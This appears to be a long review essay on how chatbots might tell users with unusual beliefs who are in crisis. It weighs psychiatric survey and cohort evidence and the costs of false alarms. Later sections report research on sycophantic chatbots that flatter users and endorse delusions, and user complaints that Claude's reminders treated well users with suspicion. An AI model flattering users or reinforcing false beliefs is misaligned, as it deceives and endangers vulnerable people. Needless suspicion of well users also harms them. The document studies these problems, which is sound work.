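Loss of function means someone can no longer do things they used to do, such as work, study, see friends or wash. In the UNIQUE study, 69.6% of the well group were in work or training, compared with 16.7% of the patients and 78.3% of the people with no psychotic-like experiences. The gap between the well group and the patients is large, but a third of the patients were in hospital at the time, and the well group came from organisations whose members tend to function well. *Functioning, symptom expression and risk along the psychosis continuum* (Butter, Shevlin and colleagues, 2023) avoided that kind of selection by using survey data on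 34,653 US adults. Functioning was poorest in people with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, followed by people with distressing experiences.

The UNIQUE patients also had far more "negative symptoms", which include flattened emotion, sparse speech and loss of motivation. They averaged 22.7 on a scale that runs to 125, while the well group averaged 3.0. These symptoms are hard to see in a chat because someone who has them may just write less, and a service that scores messages can't assess a user who sends none. Job loss is easier to notice if the user mentions it, but it may be unrelated to the belief.

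Insight, in psychiatry, is a person's recognition that an experience may come from illness or that a belief may be mistaken. A chatbot can test for it by asking what else could explain the experience. Willingness to consider other explanations is only mildly reassuring. *Psychological characteristics of religious delusions* describes 383 patients with delusions and a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis. Those with religious delusions were more willing than the others to consider alternatives, but had no better insight. Refusing to consider them is also ambiguous, since a contented medium may reject the idea that her spirits are a symptom.

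The way a person writes might reveal disorganised thought even when the content is ordinary. So and colleagues discuss a review of automated language analysis in people who have psychotic-like experiences but no diagnosis. Programs measured features such as how well one sentence follows from another. The reviewers found the approach promising, but there were too few studies and representative samples for an unbiased estimate of how well it works.

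### Recent change and intention to act

A recent change in how a person thinks, sleeps or behaves can be a reason for more care. The UNIQUE study included people in its well group only if their experiences had begun more than five years earlier, because newer ones might be the start of an illness. This was a sensible precaution in the study's design, not a finding. A woman who has talked to angels since childhood and runs a shop has a long record of managing, which someone who started talking to them last week does not have.

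A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could notice a change, but one without memory has to rely on what the user reports. A user may sincerely but wrongly say that an experience has never happened before. In interviews for the Avon birth cohort, 29.0% of the people rated by interviewers at 18 as having had a suspected or definite psychotic-like experience said at 24 that they had had none since the age of 12.

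Intention to act means having a plan that follows from the belief and could do harm. It is the most informative marker of crisis, because a crisis depends on what is likely to happen soon. Users sometimes state such plans outright, with a time and a target. *Delusional disorders with religious content* (Borisova, Kopeyko et al., 2021) reports destructive behaviour in 47.1% of 70 hospital patients with schizophrenia and religious delusions. This shows that a delusion with a religious theme can lead to serious harm, but the percentage cannot be applied to religious chatbot users, because dangerous behaviour is one reason people are admitted to hospital.

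### How well the markers predicted illness in the Avon cohort

The Avon study is the best test of whether frequency and distress improve a forecast. *A population-based cohort study examining the incidence and impact of psychotic experiences* (Sullivan, Kounali and colleagues, 2020) used interviews at ages 12, 18 and 24 with people whose mothers lived in Avon, England, and were due to give birth in 1991 or 1992. Interviewers asked 12 questions about hallucinations, delusions and interference with thoughts. They asked for details after any "yes" or "maybe", and rated an experience as definite only if an example clearly met the rating rules.

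The researchers invited 9,958 people to be interviewed at age 24, and 3,866 (39%) took part. Of these, 47 (1.2%) had a current psychotic disorder. The forecasts from age 18 are based on even fewer cases, because only 2,804 people took part at both ages. Judging by the published sensitivities, about 28 of them had the disorder at 24.

The table shows how well each marker at age 18 predicted a psychotic disorder at age 24. Except for the last row, it covers only hearing voices and believing one is being spied on, because the researchers lacked the necessary details about other self-reported experiences.

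| Marker at 18 | Positive predictive value | 95% confidence interval | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, "yes" or "maybe" | 2.9% | 1.7–4.8% | 53.6% |
| Self-report, frequent or distressing | 6.2% | 3.1–10.8% | 39.3% |
| Self-report, frequent and distressing | 13.3% | 3.8–30.7% | 14.3% |
| Interviewer's rating, definite | 10.0% | 4.7–18.1% | 32.1% |
| Definite, frequent or distressing | 12.8% | 4.8–25.7% | 21.4% |
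| Definite, frequent and distressing | 20.0% | 2.5–55.6% | 7.1% |
| At-risk mental state | 21.1% | 6.1–45.6% | 14.3% |

Specialist clinics use the term "at-risk mental state" mainly for people whose psychotic symptoms are too mild or too brief to count as a psychotic disorder. For this row, Sullivan and colleagues counted psychotic disorders that began between the ages of 18 and 24. Four of the 19 people in an at-risk mental state (21%) developed one, compared with 0.9% of everyone else.

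Each added requirement raised the positive predictive value and lowered the sensitivity. The highest predictive values come from very small groups. The 20.0% is about two people out of ten, so one more or one fewer case would have made it 30% or 10%. The 13.3% is about four out of 30.

Because sensitivity is low, the absence of these markers is barely reassuring. About 1.0% of the 2,804 people had a disorder at 24. The share was still about 0.9% among those who had not reported frequent and distressing experiences at 18, because that group included 24 of the 28 cases. A chatbot can reasonably be more concerned when a user reports frequent, frightening voices, but it has no comparable reason to be less concerned when a user reports none.

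Answers at age 12 were even less useful. Of the people with a disorder at 24, 57.6% had answered "yes" or "maybe" to at least one question at 12, but so had 39% of those without one.

These forecasts are also partly circular, because frequency and distress help define the outcome they predict. Sullivan and colleagues diagnosed a disorder when a definite experience had recurred at least monthly for six months and had caused severe distress, badly affected the person's life or led them to seek professional help. Someone who heard upsetting voices every month at 18 and still heard them at 24 could meet this definition without having got worse. Forecasts might be less accurate for a disorder that doctors had diagnosed independently.

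People with more severe experiences at 18 were more likely to be missing from the follow-up at 24. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically and got similar results, but they could not rule out bias.

The cohort also gives some evidence on how often these experiences cause distress, which the prevalence surveys left open. Among people with a definite experience since the age of 12, 54.0% called it quite or very distressing, and 29.4% had sought professional help. More than a quarter reported trouble in their social lives, and a similar share reported trouble at work or in their studies. The question was about distress at its worst, so the answers don't show how long the distress lasted. Even so, these figures make it hard to call psychotic-like experiences harmless as a class.

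### What a follow-up question can add

A chatbot has only the user's own account, and clinicians often do not confirm such accounts. In NEMESIS-2, a Dutch survey, 1,084 of 6,646 participants reported at least one psychotic-like experience to a lay interviewer. Clinicians then questioned them by telephone and confirmed the experiences of only 36% (van Nierop, van Os and colleagues, 2012, *Phenotypically Continuous With Clinical Psychosis, Discontinuous in Need for Care*).

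The other 64% had less frequent experiences and sought less help for them. But mood disorders were still 1.7 times as common among them as among people who had reported no experiences, and substance use disorders were twice as common. They had also had more upheavals in their lives recently. A user who mistakes a noise for a voice may still be right that something is the matter.

Simple questions may make up for part of what self-report lacks. Sullivan and colleagues measured how well each method ranked people by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For hearing voices and being spied on, interviewers' ratings scored 0.70 and self-report alone scored 0.68. When the researchers added frequency and distress, both scored 0.70. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that the methods are equal, but it suggests that asking how often something happens and how upsetting it is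 may achieve much of what a trained interviewer's cross-questioning does.

### Hard cases

A man writes that God has told him to leave his job and open a mission. As with Simon, the lawyer with the candle wax, it is hard to tell whether he is ill from what he believes or how certain he is. An unconventional faith is also weak evidence of illness. In the UNIQUE study, 44.6% of the well group followed a non-traditional religion, compared with 15.5% of the patients, though recruiting through spiritualist groups inflated the first figure. Many religious vocations require leaving a job, so leaving one isn't necessarily a loss of function. It is more useful to know whether he has planned the move with his church for a year or decided on it last night, and whether God has also told him to stop eating.

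A widow hears her husband call her name from the garden two weeks after his funeral. The experience is recent and she may cry as she describes it, so two of the markers are present, but her bereavement is an obvious explanation for both. She may know that he is dead and find the voice comforting. It would be more worrying if the voice told her to join him, or if she had stopped eating and washing. She could also need care for her grief even if nothing is wrong with her perception.

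Someone who believes the conspiracy theory that a government faked a moon landing shares that belief with many other people, and may spend every evening on it without coming to harm. The belief is about the world in general. If the user adds "and now they are following me because I found out", the belief centres on the user and includes a threat, which brings it much closer to the persecutory delusions that separated UNIQUE's two groups. But a user who plans to attack a building because of a widely shared theory is dangerous whether or not a psychiatrist would call the theory a delusion.

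A retired engineer says he has unified gravity and quantum mechanics, and sends forty pages. He is certain and preoccupied, and his claim is grandiose in the everyday sense, but many healthy hobbyists fit that description. A chatbot can check the algebra and see how he responds when it points out an error. Stubbornness proves little, since professionals are stubborn about their theories too. It would be more concerning if he had begun to think that physicists were poisoning him to suppress the work, or had borrowed against his house to publish it.

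In fiction and role-play, a user may write "The voices want me to burn the house down" and believe none of it, because every marker in the text may belong to a character. A classifier that scores the sentence alone will flag novelists, but a rule that exempts fiction will miss people who describe their own plans as a story. Sometimes the details show that the user is writing about themselves, such as when the character has the user's street, employer and medication. More often, the chatbot can find out only by stepping outside the story and asking.

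Someone can show nearly every marker in this section and still be right about being persecuted. A woman might write that her former husband has put a tracker on her car and reads her messages. She is terrified, thinks of little else and has stopped going to work. The markers correctly indicate that she needs help, but if her story is true, a reply that treats her fear as a symptom could leave her in danger. A chatbot usually can't verify such a story. Real mistreatment doesn't rule out illness either. In the UNIQUE study, the patients reported more discrimination over their lifetimes than either of the other groups.

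**A happy, sleepless user with grand plans.** At four in the morning, a woman writes that she has slept two hours a night all week and has never felt better. She says she has worked out how to end homelessness and will sell her flat to pay for it when the bank opens. She is not distressed, hears no voices and doesn't think anyone is against her. Her plan is extravagant, but each part of it is possible. This could still be mania, which can feel wonderful.

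Research on psychotic-like experiences offers little help with her case. UNIQUE's interviews included a score for manic states, ideas of reference and a sense of revelation, and the well group and the patients scored about the same, at 7.7 and 7.5. But the researchers dropped the questions about hypomania, a milder form of mania, when they screened participants, and only 11 of the 84 patients had a diagnosis in the category that covers mood disorders. In a diary study by So and colleagues, 96 people at risk of psychosis had fewer psychotic-like experiences on days when they felt better. That study was about ordinary ups and downs, so it doesn't show that her good mood protects her.

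Her sleep and her plan to sell her flat in the morning are the useful evidence. People who sleep badly because of a deadline or a new baby are usually tired, but she needs almost no sleep, which is a typical sign of mania. If this is new for her, the change is also evidence. The sale could ruin her within hours, and a chatbot that waited for signs of distress would probably not see them until after it went through.

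## Whether survey rates hold for people talking to a chatbot

The survey figures come from people who answered researchers' questions, mostly before anyone could discuss a strange belief with a chatbot. The argument for a high threshold depends on chatbot users having psychotic-like experiences about as often as survey respondents and faring about as well afterwards. Critics can object that a yearly rate of new illness doesn't describe how someone is today, that people who volunteer a belief may differ from people who say yes to an interviewer, and that a chatbot may have spent weeks agreeing with a user's belief, which no interviewer did.

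### A forecast over years and a judgement today

In the cohorts that Kaymaz and colleagues combined, 0.56% of people with psychotic-like experiences developed a psychotic disorder each year. Spread evenly over 52 weeks, that is about 0.011% a week, or one person in 9,300. This rate counts people who become ill during the week but leaves out those who were already ill when it began, so it understates the chance that a user who mentions a strange belief is psychotic.

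Far more people are already ill than become ill in a given week. In the Avon cohort, 1.2% of participants had a current psychotic disorder at 24, which is more than 100 times the weekly rate of new illness. Many of them would not seem acutely ill in any given week, but even if only one in ten did, they would outnumber that week's new cases by about 11 to 1. The true ratio is probably higher, because the weekly rate is for people with psychotic-like experiences, who become ill more often than the cohort as a whole.

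Delays in treatment lead to a similar conclusion. According to NIMH, people commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before treatment. If everyone waited exactly a year, for each person who became ill this week, about 51 others would have become ill in the previous 51 weeks and still be untreated. A chatbot could not identify them by asking whether they had been diagnosed, because they would not have been diagnosed yet.

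*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission". He avoided drinking water for fear of "dissolving the messages". Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. Anyone who judged him by the yearly rate for people who believe they receive special messages would have been wrong from his first evening with the chatbot.

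Records from a medical centre in Tennessee fit this pattern. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes on 215,712 patients in mental health care, written between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

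Yet 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. Since 24 of the 28 had been in outpatient treatment before, at least 13 of those 17 had earlier treatment but no earlier psychosis. If a chatbot had asked them about past psychosis, a truthful "no" would have been misleading. The study probably missed many cases, because it relied on clinicians recording that a patient used a chatbot. It found a rate of 0.013%, while OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency in a given week. The two figures are hardly comparable, since the study counts patients over more than three years and OpenAI counts users in a single week.

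One argument for a high threshold is that most people who report an odd experience are currently well, whatever happens to them later. It is a stronger argument than one based on transition rates, and it is probably right about a single fleeting hallucination. But it depends on how many people with a given belief are currently ill, which can't be determined from the World Mental Health surveys because their results exclude people with a known psychosis.

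### Telling a chatbot and answering an interviewer

Survey respondents all get the same questions, but chatbot users choose which beliefs to mention. The share of people who are ill may therefore differ between those who mention a belief and everyone who holds it. The odds of illness among those who mention it equal the odds among everyone who holds it, multiplied by how many times likelier ill believers are than well ones to mention it.

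Suppose that one in 20 people with a certain belief is ill, which makes the odds 1 to 19. If ill believers are four times as likely as the others to write to a chatbot about it, the odds become 4 to 19, and 17% of the people who write are ill. If they are half as likely, the share is 2.6%. These numbers are invented. Nobody has established whether ill believers are more or less likely to write, let alone by how much.

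There are good reasons to think that people who mention an unusual belief to a chatbot need care more often than people who report one in a survey. A belief that fills someone's day is more likely to come up in conversation, and preoccupation is one of the better signs that a person needs care. Someone who is afraid to tell their family may also tell a chatbot instead.

People at risk of psychosis also seem to use chatbots more often. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, analysed a survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 that included a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis and the distress they cause. People with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. But among the 846 who had, 22.0% of high scorers used chatbots several times a day, compared with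 9.9% of the rest. High scorers made up 28% of all users but 47% of those who used chatbots several times a day. A classifier that scores messages will therefore process messages from high scorers more often than their share of users would suggest.

More than a quarter of the people in Buck and Maheux's survey scored high on the questionnaire, but a high score only makes it more likely that a clinician would find a risk of psychosis. The respondents came from a paid online panel, and they answered only once, so Buck and Maheux could not tell whether symptoms lead to heavy chatbot use or the reverse.

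Other kinds of selection lower the ratio. People can easily try out a half-serious idea on a chatbot, so the curious, novelists and tarot readers may raise strange subjects they would never mention to an interviewer. A man who thinks a company is spying on him may refuse to type anything into its product. People whose illness has sapped their motivation may write very little.

Even when ill people do write, their accounts may leave out the illness. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Loss of insight appeared in 22% of the users' own reports and 60% of the others. Relatives may have written about more severe cases, but people who have lost insight are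 also poorly placed to report it, and a chatbot usually has only the user's account.

To find the rate among chatbot users who volunteer a strange belief, researchers would have to draw a random sample of those users and offer them clinical interviews. Until someone does this, the survey rate is a starting guess that could be too high or too low.

### A listener that agrees

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It arises partly in training, because people tend to give better ratings to answers they find agreeable. Almost all the survey respondents had their experiences without talking to a sycophantic chatbot, so their outcomes may not apply to people who do.

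The most detailed evidence of what can go wrong comes from Moore and colleagues, who collected 19 users' chat logs, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and most of the chatbots' messages as showing signs of sycophancy. The paper's introduction gives the sycophancy rate as more than 80%, but a chart gives it as more than 70%, possibly because the chart averages the participants' individual rates.

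The category of sycophancy is broad. It includes "reflective summaries", in which the chatbot restates what the user said to show understanding, as a good counsellor does. These made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. More worryingly, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user, "You're going to be: Interviewed", and predicted that others would trust and recruit them.

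None of these percentages can be applied to users in general. The participants came forward because they, or people close to them, thought a chatbot had done harm. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so they had no group of unharmed users for comparison. They also had no official diagnoses for the participants. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI admitted had become too sycophantic after an April 2025 update. However, *DelusionEval* (2026) found that newer chatbots still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals.

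These users might have become deluded even without a chatbot. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that patients in earlier decades believed radio or television was sending them messages. On this view, chatbots change what a delusion is about but not how many people have one. They accept, though, that a fluent program that replies can seem personal or authoritative in a way that a radio cannot.

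Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested the two views in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using 19 donated logs from a project with the same team and support group. They compared two statistical models that predict whether a user's next message will endorse a delusion. One uses earlier delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot, and the other uses only the user's. The model that included the chatbot's messages predicted significantly better, so those messages contained information about what users would write next that the users' own messages did not.

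In the fuller model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. The user's effect on the chatbot was strong but halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted almost twice as long. The largest average effect was that of the chatbot's delusional messages on its own later ones, which suggests that a chatbot tends to continue a delusion once it has endorsed one. The results fit a feedback loop but do not prove one. For example, a decline in the user's state during the night could affect both sides of the conversation in an order that looks like cause and effect.

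### How agreement can create conviction

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to ask whether agreement could mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. The user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% chance. "Safe" is the true answer. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

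1. The user states an opinion. She states each answer as often as she believes it, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, such as the day's headlines about vaccines. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If the reply is impartial, it reports one of the two at random and truthfully. If the reply is sycophantic, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion that the user has just stated, even if the claim is false. The share of sycophantic replies is called *π*.
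4. The user revises her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that every reply is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One report against vaccines therefore raises the user's confidence that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 60%. This makes her more likely to say so in the next round, and if she does, a sycophantic reply will support her again and raise her confidence to 69%.

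Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. She would need 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one, because 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹² is about 130. With a fully impartial chatbot, the chance of the false answer ever getting 12 reports ahead is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

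The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy (*π*). Spirals were significantly more common at *π* = 0.1 than with an impartial chatbot. At *π* = 1, half of the users spiralled, because the replies had no connection to the truth and amplified whichever opinion the user stated first. A chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion caused fewer spirals at every level, so the harm came partly from the agreement itself and not only from the false claims.

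Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. The first was to stop the chatbot from inventing claims. It could still often find a true fact that agreed with a mistaken user, because at least one of the two facts supports the false answer in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). The second was to warn users about sycophancy, so that they tried to infer how sycophantic the chatbot was. Warned users spiralled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy level *π* was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the flattery became so obvious that users learned to discount it.

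Even with both remedies, spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot once *π* reached 0.2. A truthful sycophant misled warned users more than a sycophant that made things up, probably because a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect.

The model is good evidence that agreement can produce false conviction in someone with no illness and no fault in their reasoning. It is weaker evidence about delusions, because the user in the model would change her mind after enough contrary reports, whereas people hold on to delusions despite such evidence. The model also leaves out sleep loss and friends the user could consult.

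How likely the idea seems at first also matters. A person who initially gave the idea that number plates carry orders a one-in-a-thousand chance would need 29 net reports in its favour to reach 99%, rather than 12, and in the model would hardly ever bring it up. The mechanism fits an idea that seems half plausible from the start, such as a new theory of physics, better than it fits a bizarre one.

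### Case notes, reports and interviews

Clinical records suggest that chatbot use has harmed some patients, but they don't show how often. In *AI and mental health*, Petrova (2026) describes how Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region from September 2022 to June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 of these patients. The most common problem was worsened delusions, which affected 11 patients, and six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury.

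The same search found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. The 38 are probably an undercount, because clinicians in the region do not routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard calls them "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, which also states that the study does not show a direct causal link, so some of the 38 might have got worse anyway.

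The reports to the Human Line Project raise a different problem for the survey evidence. Morrin and colleagues judged that 102 of the 185 reports involved delusions; 57% of those involved grandiose beliefs and 34% persecutory ones. But in the UNIQUE study, persecutory delusions were the clearer sign that someone was a patient. Flattery from chatbots may encourage grandiose beliefs in particular, or the support group may attract people who had them. If the difference is real, a chatbot that relied on the usual warning signs of fear and persecution would miss many of the users it was harming.

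Among the users who reported for themselves, 54.7% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8.4% mentioned a psychotic disorder. The figures for the whole sample are lower, at 32.4% and 5.9%, at least partly because the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses.

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* who said they had been through such a spiral. Participants often started with practical tasks, and many drifted into emotional support, role-play or work on sweeping theories. Several came to believe that the chatbot was alive. Some contacted outsiders about their discoveries or tried to patent them, and some lost sleep and money. People may make their experience sound more orderly when they recount it, and nine volunteers cannot represent everyone who had a similar one.

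Lost sleep and isolation could also turn a false belief into an illness. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) suggests that a chatbot available at all hours stresses people who are already vulnerable by keeping them up at night and replacing friends who might have disagreed. Hudon and Stip present this as a hypothesis, and no published study has followed users over time to test it.

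### When change is better evidence than the belief

Among users who say that number plates carry messages for them, the belief doesn't show who is in crisis, because they all hold it, but a change during the conversation might. As an invented example, if 40% of the users in crisis had become more certain and slept less over the past week, compared with 4% of the others, seeing that change would multiply the odds of a crisis by ten. To find the real figures, researchers would need logs from people who held similar beliefs and came to no harm, which the studies of donated logs lack.

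Looking for change has the advantage of comparing users with themselves. A medium who has written calmly about spirits for a year would not stand out, however odd her messages look to a stranger. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues began writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Perhaps no single message about the character looked alarming, but the shift from story to belief was a serious sign.

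A user's rising certainty may be better evidence about the chatbot's replies than about the user's health, because in the model by Chandra and colleagues even a perfect reasoner grows more certain when a chatbot keeps agreeing. It would be stronger evidence of a health problem if the certainty kept rising after the chatbot had stopped agreeing and offered a reason for doubt. Other changes matter whatever their cause, such as when a user stops sleeping, breaks with friends or starts to spend their savings.

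A transcript may not contain enough to detect such changes. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that risk often builds up over a long dialogue, but warn that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. They want researchers to ask users directly how certain they are, how open they are to counterevidence and how strongly they feel the urge to continue, and to find out how they slept afterwards. Mehta and colleagues say their labelling method, which can follow delusional messages from turn to turn, is not suitable for screening the public or for automated enforcement.

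Looking for change over time is also least useful for people who were already ill when they started using the chatbot, and they probably make up most of the users who seem acutely ill. The young man who feared dissolving his messages might have written much the same thing on his first evening as on his thirtieth.

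## What a false alarm costs and what a missed crisis costs

People who favor a high threshold assume that false alarms do real harm, while those who favor a low one assume that they do very little. Psychiatrists have faced a similar question since the 1990s, when specialist clinics began to identify young people at high risk of psychosis, most of whom would never develop it.

### What being told "at risk" does to people

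Woodberry, Powers and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional and stigma-related experiences relative to being told one is at risk*, interviewed 54 people with an average age of 18 before and after clinicians told them they were at risk of psychosis. Their negative feelings about it fell significantly, whether or not they had been told before. When asked how it felt to be told, 30 gave only positive answers. But when asked how it would affect the way they saw themselves or others saw them, 31 gave only negative answers. About two-thirds thought it better not to tell other people, and talking with the clinician did not change that.

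The study had no control group. Negative feelings fell further in people who waited longer between the two interviews, so time may explain part of the improvement. These participants had also come to a clinic because someone was already worried about them. One of them said, "Now I have a word for it", but someone who had not been looking for a word would not feel the same relief.

In *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth*, Yang, Grivel and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the stigma of the label from the stigma of the symptoms. They asked 113 patients at three clinics the same questions twice, once about being told they were at risk and once about their symptoms and experiences.

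| | Possible scores | About the symptoms | About the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | 3–12 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Secrecy | 0–5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Unfair treatment by others | 5–25 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The patients felt more ashamed of their symptoms than of the label, but they were more secretive about the label. Unfair treatment over the symptoms and over the label did not differ significantly. Of the nine significant links between stigma and self-esteem, loss of friends or quality of life, eight involved the symptoms. The ninth linked unfair treatment over the label to lower self-esteem. Most patients had received the label less than a month earlier, so any harm from it had had little time to develop. The study also looked at a single point in time, so it can't show what caused what.

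People who have not asked for help may react differently. In *The Impact and Desirability of News of Risk for Schizophrenia* (Alder, Young and colleagues, 2013), researchers in New Zealand tested psychology students for an enzyme deficiency that does not exist. Every student tested positive because the test strip reacted to sugar secretly added to the water they rinsed their mouths with. Depending on the group, the students had read that the deficiency was harmless or that it made schizophrenia, cancer or depression ten times as likely.

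After 25 minutes, the groups did not differ in mood or in cortisol, a stress hormone. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked the students how the news had affected them. All three risk groups rated it as significantly worse than the control group did, and the schizophrenia group rated it no worse than the cancer and depression groups did. The students may have exaggerated in hindsight, or the mood questionnaire may have failed to detect a difference. As a sensible precaution, the researchers had also excluded anyone with a psychological disorder or a family history of psychosis, but these are the people whom such news might upset most.

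In a separate experiment, Alder and colleagues found that 81% of students said they would want to know if they were at risk of schizophrenia. When the researchers offered a free screening appointment, 11% accepted. A developer who surveys users about whether they would want a warning may therefore greatly overestimate how many would welcome one in practice.

### The dispute over attenuated psychosis

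While preparing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association considered making this risk state an official diagnosis. *The DSM-5 proposal for attenuated psychosis syndrome* (Zachar, First and Kendler, 2020) describes how the proposal changed from "psychosis risk syndrome" to "attenuated psychosis syndrome", a diagnosis for people who already needed care because of mild psychotic symptoms. Critics worried about false positives, stigma and people being prescribed antipsychotic drugs when they would never become psychotic.

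William Carpenter and van Os, both members of the group responsible for the proposal, took opposite sides in a 2011 debate article. Carpenter, the group's chairman, supported the diagnosis because it required distress, so everyone who received it would need help whatever happened later. Many health systems, he argued, would not provide that help without a diagnosis. He also argued that people are "stigmatized by their behavior, not their diagnosis", and that families are often more accepting once they know that an illness may be behind the behaviour.

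Jim van Os argued for better access to care for the whole population. Critics of the diagnosis argued that no treatment had been proven to work for the syndrome, and that the label could lower what families and schools expected of teenagers who might not have serious symptoms for years, if ever. The high rates of transition also came from research clinics, which attract people who are unusually ill. If school counsellors applied the same criteria, the rate might be much lower.

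Outsiders also disagreed about the diagnosis. *Values and DSM-5* (Gonçalves, Dantas and Banzato, 2016) reports that the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a large American advocacy organisation, supported it but wanted a very high threshold for antipsychotic drugs. Allen Frances, who had led work on the previous edition of the manual, considered the diagnosis the worst proposal for DSM-5.

The dispute ended without settling the question of stigma. Zachar and colleagues write that the field trials included too few cases to show whether clinicians could apply the criteria reliably, and everyone then agreed to put the syndrome in a section for further study. Yang and colleagues' finding that shame comes more from symptoms than from the label gives Carpenter's side some support, though the greater secrecy about the label supports the other side.

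### How much of this applies to a chatbot

Some of the harms at issue in the DSM-5 dispute largely disappear with a chatbot. It cannot prescribe antipsychotics, which can cause weight gain and heart problems, and what it says does not normally go into a medical record. It also doesn't need to mention psychosis. It can ask how someone is sleeping, which labels them much less than calling them "at risk of schizophrenia".

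Careful wording may reduce the stigma when the subject comes up. In *Can the Stigmatizing Risks of the 'At-Risk' State Be Reduced*, Koren, Radin-Gilboa and colleagues (2018) suggested describing the at-risk state as a risk to a function that everyone has, such as telling what is real, much as doctors speak of a "high-risk pregnancy". They reported preliminary support from pilot studies in which people read about an imaginary teenager.

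Other differences make a chatbot's remark worse than a clinic's. The clinics assessed people thoroughly and then discussed the result with them in person. A chatbot may raise the possibility of illness after a single message, with someone who was not worried, and may do so again the next day. A medium who has talked to spirits for thirty years without distress would probably not feel the relief that Woodberry and colleagues found. If a chatbot persuaded her that her voices were symptoms, she might come to feel the kind of shame that Yang and colleagues found to be more closely linked to a poor quality of life.

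In the enzyme experiment, students who believed more strongly that doctors and other powerful people determine their health rated the news as worse. Someone who treats a chatbot as an authority may be similarly vulnerable to what it suggests.

Carpenter's defence of the diagnosis does not extend to chatbot users in general. In *Should the DSM-V include a diagnostic category for psychosis risk syndrome?*, he says that false positives matter "in a help-seeking group experiencing disability or distress", and calls their number in population samples meaningless. A user who begs for help resembles the people he had in mind, but the case for labelling that user is no reason to label one who mentions number plates in passing.

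Together, these studies suggest that one gentle question does little emotional harm to most people. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of repeated or explicit suggestions of illness, because no participant received such suggestions from a chatbot.

### Complaints about Claude and ChatGPT

In 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, found that long conversations triggered extra instructions to the model, which they could read in the display of its reasoning. Fitzgerald quotes several of them in *The Long Conversation Problem*. Claude was told to stop opening replies with praise and to point out flaws in dubious theories. If it noticed possible signs of mania, psychosis or "loss of attachment with reality", it was told to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved.

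Fitzgerald calls this dehumanising surveillance and compares it to overhearing a restaurant manager tell a waiter to stop being friendly to your table. He quotes a user who complained that every recent conversation with Claude had "turned into a meta discussion" about the reminders once it was long enough. He also says users began to doubt their own thinking and became reluctant to have long conversations.

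The essay is good evidence that the reminder offended some people and made them trust Claude less. It can't show how many, because it gives no counts and users who didn't mind had little reason to write about it. Some of its accusations also go beyond the instructions it quotes, which told Claude what to do if it noticed signs of illness but didn't say that a long conversation was one. But the reminder appeared based on the conversation's length, so a novelist working on chapter twelve could get it without having said anything odd.

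Fitzgerald wants companies to hide such instructions from users. This would spare users the insult of reading them, but Claude would still treat people who are well with just as much suspicion, and they would find it harder to work out why its manner had changed.

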